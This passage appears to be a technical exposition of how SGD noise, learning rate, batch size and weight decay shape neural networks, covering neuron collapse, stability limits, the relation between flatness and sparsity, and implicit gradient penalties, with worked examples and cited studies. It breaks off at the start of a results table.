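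The argument is harder to extend to a real neuron, which has many weights. Suppose the noise is equally strong in k directions and proportional to the distance from the invariant set. The log of the distance then drifts at rate μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2. The noise pulls inwards when k = 1, has no net effect when k = 2, and pushes outwards when k is larger. In *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) find that when such noise acts in many directions, the pull has to come from the average gradient or weight decay. Real gradient noise is usually stronger in some directions than in others, so it may still pull a neuron towards the invariant set. Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for the general case, but leave its application to arbitrary networks to future work.

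### Which features survive

Whether a useful feature survives depends on how its signal compares with the noise. Chen and colleagues worked this out for a student network with two trained linear layers that learns from the noisy outputs of a simpler teacher. The data contain modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. The strength s of a mode is its singular value in the data. Some modes come from the teacher, and many weak ones come only from random errors in the outputs.

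They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, label noise that acts on each mode separately, and initial weights that match the modes and are balanced between the layers. Each mode then has a single weight w in each layer, which follows the equation above with s in place of 1:

$$dw=(s-w^2)\,w\,dt+\sqrt{\eta}\,\zeta\,w\,dB$$

Here ζ is the size of the label noise, so the effective noise level is ζ√η. The student suppresses a mode when

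$$s<\frac{\eta\,\zeta^2}{2}$$

With η = 0.1 and ζ² = 10, the threshold is 0.5. Cutting η to 0.01 lowers it to 0.05 and releases every mode with a strength between 0.05 and 0.5. However, these modes don't return immediately, because by then they are extremely small. While a mode is small, its typical size in the student grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate 2s − ηζ², with time counted as steps times η:

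| Strength of the mode | Rate at η = 0.1 | Rate at η = 0.01 | Steps at 0.01 needed to undo one step at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.06 | Keeps shrinking |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 20 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.7 | About 3 |
| 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.9 | Never suppressed |

After 1,000 steps at the high rate, the mode of strength 0.4 needs about 2,900 steps at the low rate to return to its starting size, and the mode of strength 0.2 needs about 20,000. If training ends 10,000 steps after the learning rate is cut, only the stronger mode will have recovered. If the early phase lasted 5,000 steps instead, neither would recover in that time. The early phase can therefore affect the final network long after the training loss has stopped falling, and its length is a second setting alongside η.

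In their simulation, the student had 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and the teacher had 8 modes with strengths from 0.5 to 1. They trained the student for about 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3.0 and another 10,000 at 0.3. More gradient noise gave a lower test loss because the student learned less of the random error. Smaller batches had a similar benefit when ordinary batch noise replaced label noise.

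At a constant learning rate, the average size of a surviving mode settles at s − ηζ²/2. This is the same soft thresholding of the singular values that a trace-norm penalty or, in this network, a squared penalty on the weights would produce. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average also follows the penalised solution throughout training.

Individual runs fluctuate widely around the average. In the example with η = 0.1, the mode of strength 1 has an average size of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. At η = 0.01, the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Lowering η reduces the fluctuations but also lowers the threshold, so weak modes begin to return. An explicit penalty avoids this conflict because its coefficient can stay the same when the learning rate falls.

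### Counting neurons in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

To look for collapse in deep networks, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, because ReLU networks have extra symmetries that could create larger invariant sets. They counted neurons in two stages:

1. They removed vanishing neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer.
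2. They joined each remaining neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and grouped neurons whose vectors were nearly identical. The measure was a normalised squared distance, which is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for perpendicular ones, and the cut-off was 0.1.

The fraction of independent neurons is the number of groups divided by the number of neurons in the layer. For vectors of equal length, the cut-off corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95. This test is stricter than comparing activations because neurons must match in both what they respond to and how they affect the next layer. It also gives a closer estimate of how many neurons an engineer can remove, although merging neurons that are only nearly identical would change the outputs slightly.

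In some layers, large clusters of neurons had nearly the same weights after training, while in others almost all pairs of neurons stayed at a distance of about 2. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. VGG-16 had a large drop in independent neurons between its seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, so much of the added capacity went unused.

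Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the early phase, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. The later they made the cut, the fewer independent neurons the network had just before it and the higher the final test accuracy. This agrees with the linear model, but they counted the neurons before the cut, so the result doesn't show how many became independent again afterwards.

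Weight decay complicates both results. All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.1, these settings shrink a weight with no other gradient by about 0.05% per step, or to a tenth of its size in about 4,600 steps, even without noise. Weight decay also shrinks the difference between two neurons if nothing in the loss keeps them apart. A higher learning rate or a longer early phase increases both this shrinkage and the noise, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

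Chen and colleagues also varied label noise while keeping the learning rate and weight decay fixed. Fewer independent neurons remained as they replaced more labels with random wrong ones at each step. This is better evidence that the noise is responsible, but it isn't conclusive, because wrong labels also weaken the average signal, which would make it easier for weight decay to remove a neuron.

Neurons may also disappear in jumps. In Ramachandran and Sra's model, neurons merge in separate events, and whole groups can merge at once in networks with nested structure. The timing differs between runs, so the variation in the size of the largest group peaks at each merger. When two equal groups merge, the peak should come when the merger has happened in a third of the runs. Ramachandran and Sra found series of such mergers in small classifiers and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic,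 though the statistical support varied. They also observed that weight decay drove mergers under AdamW, a common variant of Adam. If the model is right, a small change in the learning rate or training time could leave the number of neurons unchanged or remove many at once.

### The batch-size problem

When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the fraction of independent neurons changed with no simple trend. They were testing whether the ratio η/B governs collapse, in which case halving the batch size would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

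They suggest two possible reasons. The theory assumes that SGD draws each example independently, but in practice it goes through the whole shuffled training set before repeating an example. Random changes to the images also add noise. Weight decay could be another reason, because a higher learning rate speeds it up, but a smaller batch doesn't for a fixed number of steps. In that case the learning rate would have a clear effect even if noise contributed little. Whatever the reason, η/B alone doesn't determine the number of neurons, so an engineer needs to test the learning rate and the batch size separately.

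### Noise, weight decay and rank

In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and measured the rank of each weight matrix by counting the singular values above 0.001 times the largest one. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more weight decay all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size and learning rate made almost no difference.

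Their explanation does not rely on the pull of random noise. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank one, so a batch of B examples changes the weights by a matrix of rank B at most. With weight decay λ, each step also shrinks all earlier contributions by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ. Eventually the weights consist almost entirely of recent updates. If the overall size of the matrix has stopped changing much, it lies within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

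$$\frac{B\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}$$

The formula gives the direction of each effect correctly, but it is a loose upper bound. For a network with layers of 10,000 neurons, B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, the bound is about 7,100 at ε = 0.3. With the more usual B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, it is about 2.4 million, far more than the layer's width. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) derives a stronger bound for SGD with ordinary weight decay.

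The two batch-size results do not necessarily conflict. Galanti and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so halving the batch size doubled the number of steps over which weight decay acted. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of steps. The studies also measured different properties, rank and identical neurons, and a layer can have low rank without any two neurons being identical.

Galanti and colleagues describe the overall effect of lower rank on generalisation as marginal, although in one set of runs that all fitted the training data perfectly, test accuracy rose steadily as the batch size and rank fell.

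### Jumps that go only one way

Noise plays a clearer part in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023). The paper studies matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones, using linear networks with at least three layers and a penalty on squared weights. In this setting, the loss has several local minima with different ranks, and GD can get stuck at one whose rank is too high.

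They proved that SGD has some chance of jumping from any such minimum to one of lower rank, and no chance of jumping back, if the penalty and the learning rate are small enough. To see why, suppose one singular value has size w in each of three layers. The push from the data is proportional to w², while the penalty's pull towards zero is proportional to w, so the penalty is stronger once w is small enough. With only two layers, both forces are proportional to w, so a strong enough signal can make even a tiny singular value grow.

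A jump can happen when SGD by chance draws entries from only a few columns of the matrix for a long time. The penalty then shrinks the weights for the other columns, because no data from those columns counteract it. For a jump to rank r in a d-by-d matrix, the proof gives a probability of at least (r/d)ᵀ over T steps, where T is of order 1/(ηλ). For r = 1, d = 2 and T = 50, this lower bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait can be extremely long.

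The wait was much shorter in their experiments, which used the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & ?\\ 0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Filling the gap with 4 gives a matrix of rank one. GD almost always fills it with a small number, which gives rank two. SGD with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. SGD could not fit the known entries with these settings, so Wang and Jacot started separate runs from various points in the first one, using η = 0.02 and λ = 0.001. Runs started before the jump ended at rank two and failed to recover the 4, while those started after it recovered the 4.

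In a similar problem, the researchers alternated between high and low settings of the learning rate and the penalty, and all the jumps came in the high periods. Because they changed both together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Depth also mattered, since on a harder matrix none of five three-layer networks jumped within the time allowed, but all five four-layer networks did.

These jumps are an unreliable way to set the rank. Their timing is random, and if training continues long enough, the rank falls to one even when fitting the data requires a higher rank. The proof also requires SGD to draw entries independently. If SGD instead uses every entry once per epoch, the long runs of favorable draws that the proof relies on may never occur.

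### When collapse removes what the network needs

The signal-to-noise rule doesn't distinguish a spurious feature from a real but weak one. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) showed this in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, using a network with a single hidden neuron that predicts w₂(w₁x)². The input was always 1 and the label was −1 or 2 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 2.25. At η = 0.001, training found this solution. At η = 0.1, the noise removed the neuron in all 1,000 runs by driving both weights to zero, where the network always predicts 0 and the loss is 2.5. Training diverged at about η = 0.11, with almost no increase in fluctuations beforehand.

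A higher learning rate does not always make collapse more likely. In another of their examples, the loss on each data point is ½hθ², where h is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −0.5, so zero is a local maximum. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − η or 1 + 2η, and the weight collapses if the product of these two factors has an absolute value below 1, which holds for η between 0.5 and about 1.28. Below that range, the weight escapes because the noise is too weak. Above it, the steps overshoot so far that the weight escapes regardless of where the loss is lower.

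Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, later proved the general condition for motion along one direction. A point attracts SGD if and only if

$$\mathbb E\,\ln\lvert1-\eta h\rvert<0$$

where h is the curvature for a randomly drawn batch. For small η and a negative average curvature, this is approximately

$$\eta>\frac{-2\,\mathbb E[h]}{\mathbb E[h^2]}$$

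The numerator is the signal that pushes the weight away, and the denominator is the strength of the noise. In the example above, the approximation puts the lower threshold at 0.4 instead of 0.5 and does not predict the upper one. Continuous-time formulas such as ηζ²/2 have the same weakness at large learning rates.

The one-neuron network and the quadratic loss are toy problems, and their designers say their relevance to deep learning remains open. An engineer can still check for this kind of failure by lowering the learning rate and seeing whether the training loss falls further. If the neurons are already very close to an invariant set, though, escaping it can take a long time, as it does for the weak modes in the linear student.

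Collapse could also hinder later training on new data, because identical neurons would still receive identical gradients and so couldn't learn different features. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) connects the attraction to invariant sets with loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn as training goes on.

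## When the flatter solution is not the sparser one

Flatness is not a reliable sign of sparsity, even though small batches and large learning rates often lead to both. The two go together in some models, but in others the flattest interpolator uses more features than the sharpest one, and training towards flatter solutions makes them less sparse.

### Small batches and flat minima

Much of the modern interest in flatness comes from an experiment on batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. All six reached more than 98% training accuracy with both batch sizes. The smaller batches gave better test accuracy for all six, by 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 5.3 points for one network on CIFAR-100.

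Keskar and colleagues measured flatness by searching a tiny box around each solution for the point with the highest loss. For the deeper of two CIFAR-10 networks, the rise in loss, as a percentage of one plus the original loss, was about 9% near the small-batch solution and 925% near the large-batch one. In a small enough box, this measure closely follows the sharpness. They proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that large batches produce too little noise to do so.

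This evidence is correlational, and some of their own results weaken it. Data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap, but the large-batch solutions stayed relatively sharp. Large batches also mean fewer updates. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues closed the gap completely in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) by adapting the number of updates. The survey also reports that Goyal and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without losing accuracy by scaling the learning rate with the batch size and adding warmup.

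### Which minima are stable

Linear stability analysis describes more exactly where training can settle by treating the loss near an interpolator as quadratic. Under this approximation, GD has a sharpness limit of 2/η. SGD has a stricter limit because the curvature changes from batch to batch.

Suppose a model has one weight, and the loss has curvature 1 on half the examples and 9 on the other half. The average curvature is 5, so GD is stable up to η = 0.4. SGD with one example per step multiplies the distance from the minimum by either 1 − η or 1 − 9η. The mean squared distance shrinks only if the squares of these two factors average less than 1, which requires η below about 0.24. At η = 0.3, GD therefore converges to this minimum, while SGD moves away from it.

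*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a real run in which the researchers switched from GD to SGD near the minimum that GD was approaching. The weights moved away from that minimum and converged to another with a slightly lower test error.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact limit for any number of weights. For a single weight whose curvature has mean h and variance v across the n training examples, it reduces to

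$$\eta\le\frac{2h}{h^2+p\,v},\qquad p=\frac{n-B}{B(n-1)}$$

where B is the batch size. For a large training set, p is about 1/B. In the example, h is 5 and v is 16, so the limit rises from 0.24 with one example per batch to 0.38 with 16 and almost 0.40 with 128. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that a smaller batch can never raise the limit. At practical batch sizes, the limit is often very close to that of GD, as *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) also notes.

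The limit on the mean squared distance is sensitive to rare, very large fluctuations. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) contrasts it with Lyapunov stability, which uses an average logarithm to describe a typical run, as the condition of Ziyin and colleagues does. The two criteria nearly coincide for most processes. In the example, a typical run converges for η up to 0.26, compared with 0.24 for the mean squared distance.

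Behavior above the limit depends on the model. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied a wide network with one linear hidden layer, a scalar input and labels that are all zero. With input values of 1 and 3 and suitably scaled weights, this network has the same two curvatures as the example. At η = 0.3, one step on each input multiplies the size of the prediction by 0.7 × 1.7, or 1.19, so a large spike in the loss is almost certain. At η = 0.25, the product is 0.94 and the prediction usually shrinks, but a chance run of 3s can still cause a spike. The probability of such a spike falls only as a power of the network's width.

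The spike lowers the curvature until training is stable again. Without a spike, a substantial fall in curvature is exponentially unlikely. In this model, the curvature is proportional to the sum of squared weights, so a spike shrinks the weights overall but need not set any of them to zero.

### Sharpness or trace

With many weights, the batch size also affects which measure of curvature determines stability. Wu and Su (2023) proved in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that with the squared loss and one example per batch, an interpolator is linearly stable only if the trace of the Hessian is at most 2/η. For GD, only the largest eigenvalue has to be at most 2/η.

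A condition that covers the batch sizes in between follows from one of Mulayoff and Michaeli's bounds. At an interpolator of the squared loss, each example's Hessian has at most one non-zero eigenvalue, and these eigenvalues average to the trace. The average of their squares is at least the square of the trace, so stability requires

$$(1-p)\,\frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i}+p\sum_i a_i\;\le\;\frac2\eta$$

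where the a_i are the eigenvalues of the full Hessian. The fraction is an average eigenvalue that gives large eigenvalues more weight, and it never exceeds the sharpness. The second sum is the trace, multiplied by roughly 1/B. With batches of 100, this condition would allow a trace close to 100 times as high as with batches of one. Since a low trace is what favours a small L1 norm in a diagonal network, stability alone gives little push towards sparsity at ordinary batch sizes.

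### The same function can be sharp or flat

Sharpness depends on both the function a network computes and how the network divides that function between its weights. The earlier two-weight model, f(x) = uvx, is trained to output 1 at x = 1. At an exact fit, the Hessian of the loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the sharpness equals the trace, u² + v². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, but the first pair has sharpness 2 and the second has sharpness 100.01. GD can settle at the first pair with any learning rate up to 1, but at the second only with rates up to about 0.02.

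ReLU networks have the same freedom, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves its contribution unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function. It also shows that every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers is infinitely flat if flatness is defined as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant.

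Rescaling can make a solution sharper without changing its predictions or its number of zero weights, so a sharp solution can generalise as well as a flat one and be just as sparse. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, reply that the rescaled networks are artificial and that SGD would probably never reach them. Flatness could therefore still be informative about the solutions training does reach. One can compare two functions fairly by giving each its flattest set of weights. In a diagonal network, this means splitting every coefficient evenly between its two weights.

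### Three features and two rankings

Even with that correction, the sparser of two solutions can be the sharper. Sanyal and colleagues show this with two training examples and three features. The inputs are (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and both targets are 3.1 in the runs described earlier. A sparse interpolator, (0, 0, 3.1), uses only the third feature, which both examples share. A denser interpolator, (2.19, 2.19, 0), uses a separate feature for each example.

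At the sparse solution, both predictions depend on the same two weights, so all the curvature lies in one direction and the eigenvalues are 6.2 and 0. At the dense solution, the predictions depend on different weights, and the curvature is spread over two directions, each with an eigenvalue of 4.38. The dense solution is therefore flatter, as measured by the largest eigenvalue.

At η = 0.3, the stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, is 6.7, so GD could settle at either solution. In the earlier run it ended near the sparse one. At η = 0.4 the limit is 5, and the sparse solution is too sharp for GD to settle there. Any interpolator where GD can settle at this rate has a third coefficient of at most about 1.05, and its other two are at least 1.45. The gain and drift describe how the run moves away from the sparse solution.

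The trace gives the opposite ranking. Adding the eigenvalues gives 6.2 for the sparse solution and 8.77 for the dense one. All three features have a mean square of 1, so with evenly split weights the trace is exactly twice the L1 norm. The Hessians of the individual examples also give the stability limits for SGD with one example per batch:

| | Sparse (0, 0, 3.1) | Dense (2.19, 2.19, 0) |
|---|---|---|
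| L1 norm | 3.1 | 4.38 |
| Sharpness | 6.2 | 4.38 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 6.2 | 8.77 |
| Highest stable η under GD | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Highest stable η under SGD, one example per batch | 0.32 | 0.23 |

At the sparse solution, both examples have the same curvature in the same direction, so sampling them one at a time adds no instability. At the dense solution, each direction has curvature 8.77 for one example and zero for the other, so sampling halves the largest learning rate at which training is stable. At learning rates between 0.23 and 0.32, SGD can settle at the sparse solution but not at the dense one. Between 0.32 and 0.46, GD can settle at the dense solution but not at the sparse one.

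This is why label noise, which lowers the trace when η is small, favours the sparse solution, and why GD at a large learning rate eventually excludes it.

In this example, a larger learning rate also quickly weakens the push of label noise towards sparsity. With label noise added during full-batch training, the penalty that Damian and colleagues derived is lowest exactly at the sparse solution for any learning rate η below about 0.19. Above that rate, the lowest point moves towards the dense solution, and at η = 0.3 it is 63% of the way there.

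Wu and Su found a similar difference between SGD and GD in a larger diagonal network. They used 1,000 features, 300 examples and three non-zero coefficients equal to 1, and started from large random weights so that a small initialisation could not explain any sparsity. Under SGD, the trace stayed close to 2/η, and the test error fell considerably as they raised the learning rate. Under GD, the sharpness, the trace and the test error hardly changed. They capped the length of the gradient to prevent early divergence, but the cap no longer had any effect near convergence.

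This limit is useful for setting sparsity only near the highest workable learning rate. The true coefficients have an L1 norm of 3, so their trace is about 6 and they are stable up to η ≈ 0.33. At η = 0.03, the trace can be as high as 67, which allows an L1 norm more than ten times the true one. A user who doesn't know the true norm can't tell in advance which learning rate makes the limit tight but still allows the true solution.

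The result also depends on the data. Wu and Su assumed uncorrelated features of equal size. They note that if every feature has a non-zero mean, stability may limit the L1 norm under GD as well as SGD. This agrees with the finding by Even and colleagues that large learning rates helped GD when the features shared a large mean.

### Lower sharpness, larger norm

The conflict between flatness and small norms also appears in ordinary networks. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, 2026) trained networks with full-batch GD at many learning rates, starting from the same weights and stopping at the same training loss. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 images, either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tested other widths and depths, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

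In all of these, the final network changed abruptly in character at a critical learning rate

$$\eta_c\approx\frac{2}{s}$$

where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before the loss falls to the chosen level. Below η_c, the learning rate had almost no effect on the final sharpness or norm. Above it, the sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η, while the L1 norm of the weights rose roughly linearly, sometimes after a small initial dip. The L2 norm and the trace norm followed the same pattern. The norm also grew steadily during each run at the edge of stability, so the larger values were not a side effect of the oscillations.

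One run at a very small learning rate is therefore enough to predict the critical learning rate at which the effect begins and how sharp the solutions will be above it, but not how fast the norm will rise. The critical rate has to be measured again for each dataset, architecture, initialisation and target loss.

Matveev and colleagues measured norms rather than counting zeros, and their theoretical model shows how the two measures can differ. The model is a diagonal network that fits a single example, with each coefficient equal to the square of one weight. For the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 2, the interpolator with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1), with sharpness 16. The flattest is (2, 0), with sharpness 8 and twice the norm. Both have one nonzero coefficient. At η = 0.15, however, the sharpness can be at most 13.3, and the interpolator at that limit is (0.67, 0.67), which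 has two. As the learning rate rises, the solution can therefore become less sparse before it comes close to the flattest one, and in their model GD often diverges before getting that close.

The experiments with rising norms used full-batch GD and measured weights, so they do not necessarily conflict with the sparser activations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found at large learning rates with minibatch noise. In the diagonal network, a larger learning rate likewise made solutions sparser under SGD but denser under GD.

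### Does flatness predict test accuracy?

Kaur and colleagues found that flatness did not reliably improve accuracy on new data, which weakens the case for accepting some loss of sparsity in exchange for flatness. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation until it reached 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100, raising the learning rate lowered the sharpness and improved test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it also lowered the sharpness, but test accuracy levelled off. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with similar sharpness, but the small-batch networks were still much more accurate.

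In another experiment, raising the learning rate and batch size together, while keeping both fairly small, lowered the sharpness but left test accuracy about the same, as the linear scaling rule predicts. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was therefore a better guide to accuracy than flatness was.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which adds an explicit sharpness penalty, is a more direct test because the learning rate can stay fixed. Stronger penalties lowered sharpness with batches of both 100 and 5,000, but improved accuracy only with batches of 100. With batches of 5,000, accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Kaur and colleagues also found that too much dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered both sharpness and accuracy, while batch normalisation improved accuracy without consistently lowering sharpness.

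Explicit regularisation can make a network sharper and still improve its generalisation. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100 with regularisation tended to have a larger top Hessian eigenvalue than those trained without it, but they generalised better. Among the unregularised networks, larger batches gave sharper solutions, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

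Matveev and colleagues report that *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found no notable correlation between flatness and accuracy, even with a measure of flatness that rescaling does not affect. Sharper solutions generalised better in several cases. Accuracy did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate.

Sharpness is also an imperfect guide within a single training run. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) compares two rules for choosing which epoch's weights to keep. For a ResNet-20, choosing the epoch with the lowest top Hessian eigenvalue gave 55.4% accuracy on a related dataset, while a criterion based on all the eigenvalues gave 56.9%.

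However, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) found an association between test scores and a bound on the top eigenvalue in networks with smooth activation functions. It compared the solutions with a low bound, about 90% of the total, with a small group of outliers with large values. An unusually sharp solution may therefore be a warning sign, even if small differences in sharpness mean little.

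In Matveev and colleagues' experiments, the networks with the smallest norms never had the lowest test error, but how the error changed with flatness depended on the task. On 5,000 handwritten digits with the squared loss, the error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose again as the solutions became flatter. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same loss, the error did not follow this pattern. In their theoretical regression model, the minimum-norm solution generalises better than the flattest one, but in a comparable classification model, the flattest solution generalises better.

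Accuracy attributed to flatness may sometimes come from a small norm. When the task is to factorise a fully known matrix, the flattest solutions also have the smallest trace norm, and a small trace norm is already known to help recover low-rank matrices. A correlation between flatness and accuracy in such a problem therefore can't show which property is responsible.

The arrangement of the data matters as well. Wu and Su proved that stable solutions generalise in a two-layer ReLU network if there are enough training examples. Their bound on the test error is d times smaller for SGD than for GD at the same learning rate, where d is the number of input dimensions. They assumed inputs spread evenly over a sphere and neurons without a bias term. Every neuron is then active on half of all possible inputs, so large weights necessarily produce high curvature. In Liang's example of neural shattering,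 by contrast, the large weights belonged to rarely active neurons and added little to the average curvature, so the solution could be flat and still predict badly.

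## Replacing minibatch noise with an explicit gradient penalty

Replacing minibatch noise with an explicit penalty directly tests what the noise contributes. Theory suggests penalizing the squared length of each batch's gradient, because SGD at small learning rates behaves as if the loss included a term proportional to it. An image classifier trained with this penalty and without minibatches came within a tenth of a percentage point of SGD's accuracy, but the experiment did not measure sparsity.

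### A penalty hidden in the learning rate

Gradient flow changes direction continuously as the gradient changes, while GD keeps the same direction for a whole step. If gradient flow runs for a time η, the weights change by approximately

$$-\eta\nabla L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$$

where H is the Hessian. A GD step has only the first term. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a modified loss whose gradient flow stays closer to GD. To cancel the second term, the flow needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the modified loss is

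$$L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

On the loss ½ax² with ηa = 0.2, a GD step multiplies x by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss. At ηa = 1.5, GD multiplies x by −0.5 and the modified flow multiplies it by 0.07. The modified loss applies at moderate learning rates but not at the edge of stability, because its flow does not reproduce GD's oscillation.

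In the earlier model that predicts u·v with a target of 1, the penalty equals (η/2)(u² + v²)L. It favours small weights during training but is zero at every exact fit, so unlike label noise, it can't move the weights from one interpolator to another. It can only affect which interpolator training reaches, by changing the path the weights take. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to exact fits with a smaller u² + v². An explicit penalty with a much larger coefficient, combined with a very small learning rate, brought u² + v² close to its smallest possible value for an exact fit. GD would have diverged at the learning rate needed to get the same effect implicitly.

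### Why the penalty has to be taken batch by batch

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to an epoch in which SGD uses each of m batches once. The second-order part of the change in the weights is a sum over pairs of batches, because each step shifts the point at which later batches compute their gradients. Gradient flow over the same time has a similar sum, but it also pairs each batch with itself. Averaged over all orders of the batches, these missing terms are the only difference, and they produce the modified loss

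$$L+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^m\lVert\nabla L_k\rVert^2
= L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^m\lVert\nabla L_k-\nabla L\rVert^2$$

where L_k is the loss on batch k. GD has the first penalty on the right too. The second penalises the gradient noise itself, and its strength is roughly proportional to η/B. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) describes the same kind of term for the loss on each separate batch.

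The second penalty, which applies to each batch's gradient, can reproduce the shrinkage that drives neurons to zero. In the earlier example, SGD multiplies a weight θ by 1.1 on half the batches and by 0.9 on the other half. The full gradient is zero, so penalizing it has no effect. The batch gradients are ±0.1θ/η, and penalizing them shrinks the weight by 0.5% per step, or about 1% over two steps, which matches the shrinkage from minibatch noise.

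A similar match holds in the diagonal linear network. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, proved that a small penalty of (γ/2)‖∇L‖² changes the effective initialisation of each coefficient to approximately

$$\alpha\,\exp\!\Big(-\gamma\int_0^\infty g(t)^2\,dt\Big)$$

where g is the full-batch gradient for that coefficient. With γ = η/2, this is the gain of GD at small learning rates. The full-batch penalty should therefore have the same weakness as GD on centred data, where the gain is largest on the useful features. Averaging the squared gradients of separate batches instead gives the more even gain of SGD. Karakida and colleagues did obtain sparser solutions with a full-batch penalty, but their features had a mean of 5, the case in which large learning rates also help GD.

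The theory requires mη to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their experiment, with batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, mη was about 24 at the best learning rate. The penalty still worked as predicted. They trained a Wide-ResNet at η = 2⁻⁹ and replaced η in the penalty with a separate coefficient λ. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without the penalty.

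The penalty also removed most of the benefit of a large learning rate. Without the penalty, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy, but the two were equal when the penalty was added.

The formula offers another explanation for the result Mohtashami and colleagues got when they reused each batch for ten small steps. Reusing a batch n times at a learning rate of η/n keeps the noise about the same but makes the implicit penalty n times weaker. When Smith and colleagues tried this on a larger Wide-ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16 steps.

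These results do not carry over to every optimiser. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding term for Adam involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and it typically makes that sum harder to reduce.

### Training a classifier without minibatches

Unlike Smith and colleagues, who replaced the large learning rate, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept a large learning rate and replaced the minibatches in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing each update from all 50,000 training images. Every run used momentum and weight decay, and the runs in the table also used random crops and flips.

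| Training run | Updates | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
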